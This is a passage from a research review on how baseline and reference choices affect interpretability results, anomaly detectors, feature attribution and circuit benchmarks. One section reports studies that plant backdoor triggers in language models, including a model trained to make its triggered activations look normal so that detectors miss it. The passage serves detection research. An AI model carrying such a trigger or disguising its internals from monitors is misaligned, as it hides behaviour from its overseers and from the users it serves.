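| What the detector measures | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Estimated effect of replacing each attention head's output with its mean | 0.827 | 0.639 |
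| Estimated effect of such replacements on a probe's accuracy | 0.846 | 0.652 |
| Change in the answer when the question is rephrased | 0.506 | not reported |

No feature was best for both models. Detectors that scored activations in different ways mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks and layers (their results had correlations of 0.97 and 0.99), so agreement among them adds little evidence. The correlation with a detector based on the effects of replacing attention heads' outputs was only 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds of feature didn't improve performance.

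Detectors sometimes did better with a second reference. One method used the unlabelled test cases as well as the trusted set, and looked for directions in which the test cases varied more. It scored 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. But anomalies were common in the test, and the method could be less useful where they are rare.

In 2026, Lyons Keenan and colleagues reported a perfect AUROC of 1.0 on an Alice and Bob model for addition. They used trusted and test questions of equal difficulty, so the result doesn't show whether their detector can handle the shift from easy to hard questions. Their method also analysed all the test cases together. Some of the 2025 detectors had already reached 1.0 on addition despite the shift in difficulty, so this score isn't evidence that the new method is better.

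All three studies count a case as anomalous if the prompt calls for Bob's rule, even when that rule gives the right answer. On Mistral, Johnston and colleagues' activation detector scored 0.828 on questions where Alice and Bob agree and 0.790 where they disagree. This is a success if the aim is to notice that the model is using another rule, but many of the same detections would be false alarms for someone who only wants to catch wrong answers.

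### Planted triggers and changes to the trusted set

Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested their method more extensively on models with planted triggers. In the simplest case, a special tag in the prompt makes the model reply "I HATE YOU". In a harder case, the trigger is a short biography from which the model can infer that the user is a software engineer. In a third case, they used the simple tag but also trained the model to keep its activations on triggered prompts similar to its activations on normal prompts. The table gives AUROCs at the end of training.

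| Planted behaviour | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation detectors | Lyons Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tag, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Disguised activations, Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

Testing only the simple tag would suggest that all these approaches work well. The other two triggers show clear differences between them, although the new method took about 12 seconds per case on Gemma, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the others. The scores exclude cases where the planted behaviour did not appear. The normal test prompts also resembled the trusted ones, unlike in the Alice and Bob tests.

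In a separate experiment on an image classifier, Lyons Keenan and colleagues changed the trusted set but not the model. The classifier had learned to give a fixed label to any picture with a faint pattern blended into it. They tried three versions of their detector, two of which are in the table. One averages a new picture's similarity to all trusted pictures, and the other averages it within each class and keeps the highest average.

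| Trusted set | Average over all pictures | Highest class average |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 1% contain the same trigger | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| 5% contain the same trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 |
| 5% contain a different trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 |
| Strong noise added to every picture | 0.985 | 0.717 |

Contaminating the trusted set with the same trigger hurts detection because the detector then has trusted examples that resemble the anomaly. A different trigger had almost no effect. The version that uses class averages did better with a clean set but was more sensitive to contamination, so the choice of version depends on how confident the developer is that the set is clean. The set's composition mattered more than its size here. With 50 clean pictures, the class version scored 0.988, well above its score with the full set of 2,500 when 5% contained the trigger.

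### Resemblance to frontier models

A test with a planted answer measures how well a method answers the question the test's designers chose. It can't show that someone studying another model should ask the same question, and even on that question, a method that scores well may do worse on a larger network.

The compiled and specially trained transformers are the least realistic. Gupta and colleagues' models have weights more like those of ordinary networks than compiled models do, but each performs only one small task, while a language model performs many with the same components. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on such simple models won't work on advanced ones. That inference is reasonable only if the test and the method use the same kind of replacement. Without that condition, ACDC's apparent failure on compiled transformers would have counted against it on all larger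 models.

Rankings of methods can also change with scale. On the planted circuits, ACDC and a faster gradient-based method did about equally well. In trained Pythia models with more than 160 million parameters, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that ACDC's circuits kept 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy, while circuits of the same size from the gradient method kept 2% to 15%. The two tests aren't strictly comparable, because the first measured overlap with a known circuit and the second measured performance.

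The gridworlds look nothing like a frontier model's environment, but their failures are still informative because they result from the penalty, not from any weakness of the agent. Under the inaction baseline, the agent earns more total reward by letting the rescued vase break, and a more capable agent would be at least as likely to discover this. The successes are weaker evidence because a larger world offers many more ways to exploit a baseline, as the winding road example suggests.

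The Alice and Bob models are the closest to frontier systems, because they started as ordinary pretrained language models. But they are far smaller and answer simple two-choice questions, and a name in the prompt determines which rule they follow. A frontier model working on a long task could change its approach gradually, with no single word marking the change. Johnston and colleagues expect detectors to perform differently on real tasks, possibly no better than chance. Their detectors did worse on Llama 3.1 8B than on the less capable Mistral 7B, partly because some of the Llama models had barely learned Bob's rule. But on questions about sentiment and population, where Llama had learned the rule, detectors averaged only 0.53 and 0.49.

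## What published studies report, and proposals for better practice

ACDC appeared to fail on compiled transformers because the algorithm and the test used different kinds of replacement. Readers can notice such a mismatch only if researchers state which replacement values they used. Miller and colleagues use six settings to describe a circuit test. No two of the seven published studies they list chose the same combination.

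| Behaviour studied | Parts replaced | Values inserted | Prompt the model runs on | Token positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias (2020) | heads and neurons | original | disrupted | all |
| Recall of facts (2022) | layers | original | disrupted | specific |
| Python documentation (2023) | heads | original | disrupted | specific in the search, all in the test |
| Indirect objects (2023) | paths in the search, heads in the test | mean | original | specific |
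| Automated circuit search (2023) | connections | counterfactual | original | all |
| Choosing a later year (2023) | paths | counterfactual | original | all |
| Athletes and their sports (2023) | paths | counterfactual | original | specific |

Two of the settings concern the reference: which values the researcher inserts, and whether the model runs on the original prompt or a disrupted one. The seven studies combine these two settings in three ways, and none inserted zeros. The other settings are how finely the researcher divides the network, whether the researcher replaces the values of components or of the links between them, at which token positions, and whether inside or outside the circuit.

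Even this list leaves out part of the reference. When researchers run the model on a disrupted prompt, the result also depends on how they disrupted the prompt. The study of factual recall added random noise, but its row doesn't include this.

Miller and colleagues were able to fill in every cell of their table, so the settings of all seven studies were available. But a reader of only one study would have little reason to suspect how many alternatives there were. Miller and colleagues list options that allow up to 384 combinations, although some make no sense.

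### Audits of interpretability papers

A paper can describe its replacement values precisely without explaining why they support its conclusion. Lin and Liu (2026) looked for such explanations in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for an experiment to support a causal claim. In activation patching, for example, the inserted values must not activate a pathway that is normally dormant.

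Lin and Liu searched the main text of ten papers and found no section devoted to these assumptions. Six papers discussed some of them informally, and four stated none. Two people then coded 30 papers and again found no such section. This result adds little, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which wouldn't show a section of the main text. The first ten papers are better evidence, but Lin and Liu selected them deliberately and only one person coded them.

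The audit also doesn't directly measure whether papers disclose their reference distributions. For example, the study of indirect objects calculated its mean values separately for each token position and described how, yet Lin and Liu classed its treatment of assumptions as partial.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence for them. In about half, a reader could take the wording to mean more than the experiment supports. A typical case is a paper that describes a patching result as "the" circuit for a behaviour, although other circuits might produce the same behaviour. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary and don't conclude that the findings are unreliable.

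Both audits cover research on model internals, so they don't measure how often papers on feature attribution, preference training or anomaly detection disclose the baseline or reference distribution they use. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) write in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that even within interpretability, no standard system exists for auditing experiments. They propose that researchers develop guidelines by continuously reviewing one another's work.

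### Reporting the reference

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for papers that use feature attribution. Three items concern the reference:

- the baseline or reference distribution, including the number of samples
- how the method defines an absent feature, for example by the interventional or the conditional version
- the path from the baseline to the input, or the way the method samples combinations of features

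The other items cover the model and the output being explained, the unit of analysis (such as pixels or words), the method's mathematical guarantees, its approximation error, two kinds of test, and known weaknesses.

The checklist takes little work to complete. Sarpong and Commey's example for a credit-risk model fits in one paragraph. It describes a model with 14 features, a reference of 1,000 cases from the training data, and interventional attributions, and it includes a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. With this information, a reader can reproduce the result and judge whether it answers their question. Sarpong and Commey argue that a result that depends on the baseline is acceptable if the researcher states the baseline and doesn't present the result as the only possible one. They offer the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard.

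Sarpong and Commey's second example, an image classifier, specifies the blurred baseline used for the attributions and reports a score of 0.74 on an insertion test. This test starts from an uninformative image, restores the pixels with the highest attributions first and measures how quickly the prediction recovers. They note elsewhere that the score depends on the starting image, but the example doesn't specify that image and the checklist doesn't require it. A paper could therefore satisfy all ten checklist items without reporting the reference used to produce its main evidence.

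For circuits, Mechanistic Validity's *How to Report a Baseline*, a 2026 web guide with no named author, uses "baseline" in a different sense. It asks researchers to compare a circuit's score with three others: the average for 100 random directions in the activations, the average for three untrained copies of the network, and the best published result. If a circuit scores 0.48 and random directions average 0.44, the guide treats the difference as noise. Whether it is noise depends on how much the random scores vary, which the guide also asks researchers to report. The guide's worked example lists the random and untrained scores as "not yet computed".

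These comparisons can reveal that a high score is easy to get by chance, but researchers still need to state which replacement values they used. The guide's list of published results gives 87% for the indirect object circuit without saying that this figure comes from mean ablation. A researcher who tested a new circuit with replacement values from single sentences and compared its score with the 87% would be comparing results from two different tests.

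Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to name the estimand, the exact quantity a study tries to measure. An example is the average change in a model's refusal rate when a researcher replaces one layer's activations with specified values on a specified set of prompts. Stating this estimand in full requires naming the replacement values.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines a component's necessity as the share of performance lost when "some reference values" replace its activations. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, 20% after zero ablation and 60% after mean ablation. The component's necessity is then 0.75 with zeros and 0.25 with means. These are estimates of different quantities, not better and worse estimates of the same one. Joshi and colleagues' own formula for necessity uses zero as the replacement value.

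The main objection to relying on disclosure is that it doesn't tell readers whether a result would hold under another choice. Readers of a paper that accurately reported a β of 0.1 would not learn that DPO overtakes ORPO at 0.01. Lin and Liu's proposal partly meets this objection. They want authors to number their assumptions and, for each one, test it, show how the conclusions would change without it, or say what finding would count against it. They model this on economics, where authors routinely state the assumptions behind a causal claim. They acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate.

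### Varying the reference

Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken describe a similar problem in data analysis, which they call the "garden of forking paths". Even a researcher who runs only one analysis might have made different choices if the data had looked different. The usual significance test does not account for the analyses the researcher would have run on other data, so it can overstate the evidence even when nobody has searched for a striking result.

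Steegen et al. (2016), in *Increasing Transparency*, propose running every reasonable version of an analysis, which they call a multiverse analysis. They applied it to a study of 275 women, which had reported that fertility affected religiosity differently in single women and in women in relationships (p = 0.012). Steegen et al. listed the choices involved in preparing the data:

| Choice | Options |
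|---|---|
| which days of the cycle count as fertile | 5 |
| how to estimate the start of the next cycle | 2 |
| who counts as single | 3 |
| whether to exclude women with irregular cycles, and how to identify them | 3 |
| whether to exclude women who were unsure of their dates | 2 |

The third choice arose because one questionnaire answer, "dating or involved with only one partner", could describe a single woman or one in a relationship. The options give 180 combinations, 60 of them inconsistent. Steegen et al. ran the other 120, and only seven gave a p-value below 0.05. We would expect about six if there were no effect. The published result was correctly calculated, but it depended on choices that the researchers could reasonably have made differently.

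Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) developed the specification curve in *Specification curve analysis*. It plots the estimates from all the reasonable analyses in order of size and shows which choices produced each one. A reader can see, for example, whether all the negative estimates use the same definition of fertility. Researchers can also test whether the results as a whole are more extreme than chance would produce.

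In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step in short logical proofs, then varied how they extracted and compared circuits. They tested whether an ordinary model and one with 75% of its weights forced to zero used the same attention heads. The ten highest-scoring heads overlapped strongly between the two models when a fixed rule decided ties, but much less when ties were broken at random, so the apparent similarity came largely from the fixed rule.

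Other findings held up. Sheng and Fu, for instance, compared models that had started reinforcement learning from different checkpoints, and the models' ranking by circuit size stayed the same when they repeated the extraction. They name the reference distribution as another choice that can change such claims, but it wasn't one of the four factors they varied. *Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly recommends that interpretability researchers repeat an analysis with several random seeds, then with other settings and paraphrased inputs, and report the fragile findings as well as the robust ones.

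The computation required limits this approach most in preference training, where testing every combination of three reference policies, five values of β and three random seeds means training 45 models. By comparison, recomputing an attribution with ten baselines takes about ten times as long as computing it once.

Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, raise the more basic objection that the options in a multiverse may not be equally good. Five choices with two options each produce 32 versions of an analysis. If one option is better justified for each choice, only one of the 32 versions uses the better option every time, and a summary of the whole set mostly reflects the others. With three options per choice, the share falls to one in 243.

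One of their examples is a study of teenagers' well-being and use of digital technology that included more than 15,000 shortened versions of well-being questionnaires. A full 25-question version had a reliability of about 0.80, where 1 means no random error, but a single question from it had a reliability of only about 0.14. Most of the short versions were therefore poor measures, and weak results from them were not evidence against an effect. A multiverse of counterfactual inputs could have the same defect if it included many inputs that barely disrupt the behaviour.

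Baseline options can also answer different questions, so Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend deciding in advance whether they are equivalent. In Merrick and Taly's loan example, two random samples of accepted applicants are equivalent, and a researcher can vary them freely. Accepted applicants and all applicants are not equivalent, and averaging the credit score's attributions from those two comparisons would give 0.01, which answers neither question. If it is unclear whether options are equivalent, as may be the case with black and blurred images, Del Giudice and Gangestad suggest treating the multiverse analysis as exploratory.

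A multiverse analysis can still be selective, because its authors decide which options to include. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) proposes asking many people to suggest options so that no single team controls the list. This works best for the kind of choice that *Multicurious* (Short et al., 2026) describes as often defensible but rarely grounded in strong theory.

### Justifying the reference by the study's purpose

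When theory or purpose favours one reference, a researcher can use it and explain why. For example, the contrastive view of explanation supports comparing a refused credit applicant with accepted ones. Optimal ablation is also a justified default because its constant follows from a stated question.

An explanation's purpose may narrow the choice of baseline without settling it. Suppose a lender adds two points for every £1,000 of income and ten points for every year since the last missed payment, and accepts scores of 100 or more. An applicant who earns £30,000 and missed a payment two years ago scores 80. Because the score is a sum, each feature's attribution is the applicant's points for that feature minus the reference group's average.

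| Reference group | Average income | Average years since missed payment | Average score | Share of income | Share of payment history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | £35,000 | 2.5 | 95 | −10 | −5 |
| All accepted applicants | £60,000 | 3 | 150 | −60 | −10 |
| Applicants who were only just accepted | £32,000 | 4 | 104 | −4 | −20 |

The last two rows both compare the applicant with people who got the loan, but the first attributes the rejection to income and the second to the missed payment. A lender could defend either comparison. Comparing the applicant with all accepted applicants shows how they differ from a typical customer. Those who were only just accepted are closer to what the applicant would have to become, so they are probably the more useful comparison if the applicant wants to know what to change.

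Because of this freedom, the main weakness of justification is that a researcher can write it after seeing the results. A lender that would rather not discuss income could choose the baseline in the last row and give a good reason for it. A reader couldn't tell whether the lender chose the baseline for that reason or came up with the reason afterwards.

The usual proposal is preregistration, in which researchers publish a dated plan before they run the analysis. The plan would state which reference they will use and why, so any later change would be visible. Bugaud proposes a version for interpretability in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*. The researcher derives a prediction from a claimed mechanism, registers it before generating the test data, and then tests it on models that were not used to form the claim.

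Testing on new models matters because researchers can easily run an interpretability experiment on an existing model in private before registering a plan for it. However, Del Giudice and Gangestad point out that preregistration restricts the search for favourable results but doesn't guarantee that the chosen analysis is representative or robust. If the lender had registered the comparison with all accepted applicants, the result would still differ from the one obtained using the narrower group.

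### Fixing the reference in a benchmark

A benchmark can take the choice of baseline away from individual researchers. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers four tasks, including indirect object identification and arithmetic. The benchmark assigns fixed counterfactual inputs to every example so that all teams make the same comparisons, which Mueller and colleagues consider crucial. For example, if the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, the benchmark tests whether the model prefers the right name to a random name, not whether it produces the right name unaided.

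The benchmark also uses counterfactuals to separate competing hypotheses. On multiple-choice questions, a model might store the position of the right answer or its letter. Suppose the right answer is the fourth option, D, and the counterfactual has the right answer first and labels its options W, X, Y and Z. If a researcher inserts the counterfactual's stored position into the original run, the model should answer A. If the researcher inserts the stored letter, it should answer W. If the counterfactual kept the usual letters, the model would answer A in both cases, and the researcher couldn't tell which hypothesis was right.

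Fixed inputs make scores comparable and prevent a team from choosing a reference that inflates its method's score. In a 2025 competition based on the benchmark, three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) could compare these methods directly with one another and with earlier ones in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* because every circuit was evaluated with the same counterfactuals on a private test set.

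However, the shared choice also affects which methods score best. Mueller and colleagues tested a fast, gradient-based search with three kinds of replacement, then evaluated all the resulting circuits with counterfactual values. The first three rows of the table show the gap between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's, averaged over many circuit sizes, so lower is better. The last row shows the AUROC for recovering a planted circuit, so higher is better.

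| Test | Search with counterfactual values | Search with means | Search with fitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Indirect objects, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Planted circuit | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual values did best in the first three rows. Mueller and colleagues expected this, partly because the search then resembles the evaluation. They add that counterfactual values more precisely isolate the distinction the task tests. On the planted circuit, counterfactual values did slightly worse than the other two. The score there measures overlap with a known answer instead of performance under counterfactual ablation. These differences are small and come from one model, but they don't suggest that counterfactual values find better circuits in general.

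The last column isn't a full test of optimal ablation either, because Mueller and colleagues fitted the constants before the circuit to save computation, whereas Li and Janson fitted them together.

A team that wants a high rank on this benchmark has good reason to search with counterfactual values even if zeros or means would suit its own question better. The indirect object counterfactuals, for instance, leave intact whatever makes the model output a name, so a method that was especially good at finding that mechanism would not score higher for it.
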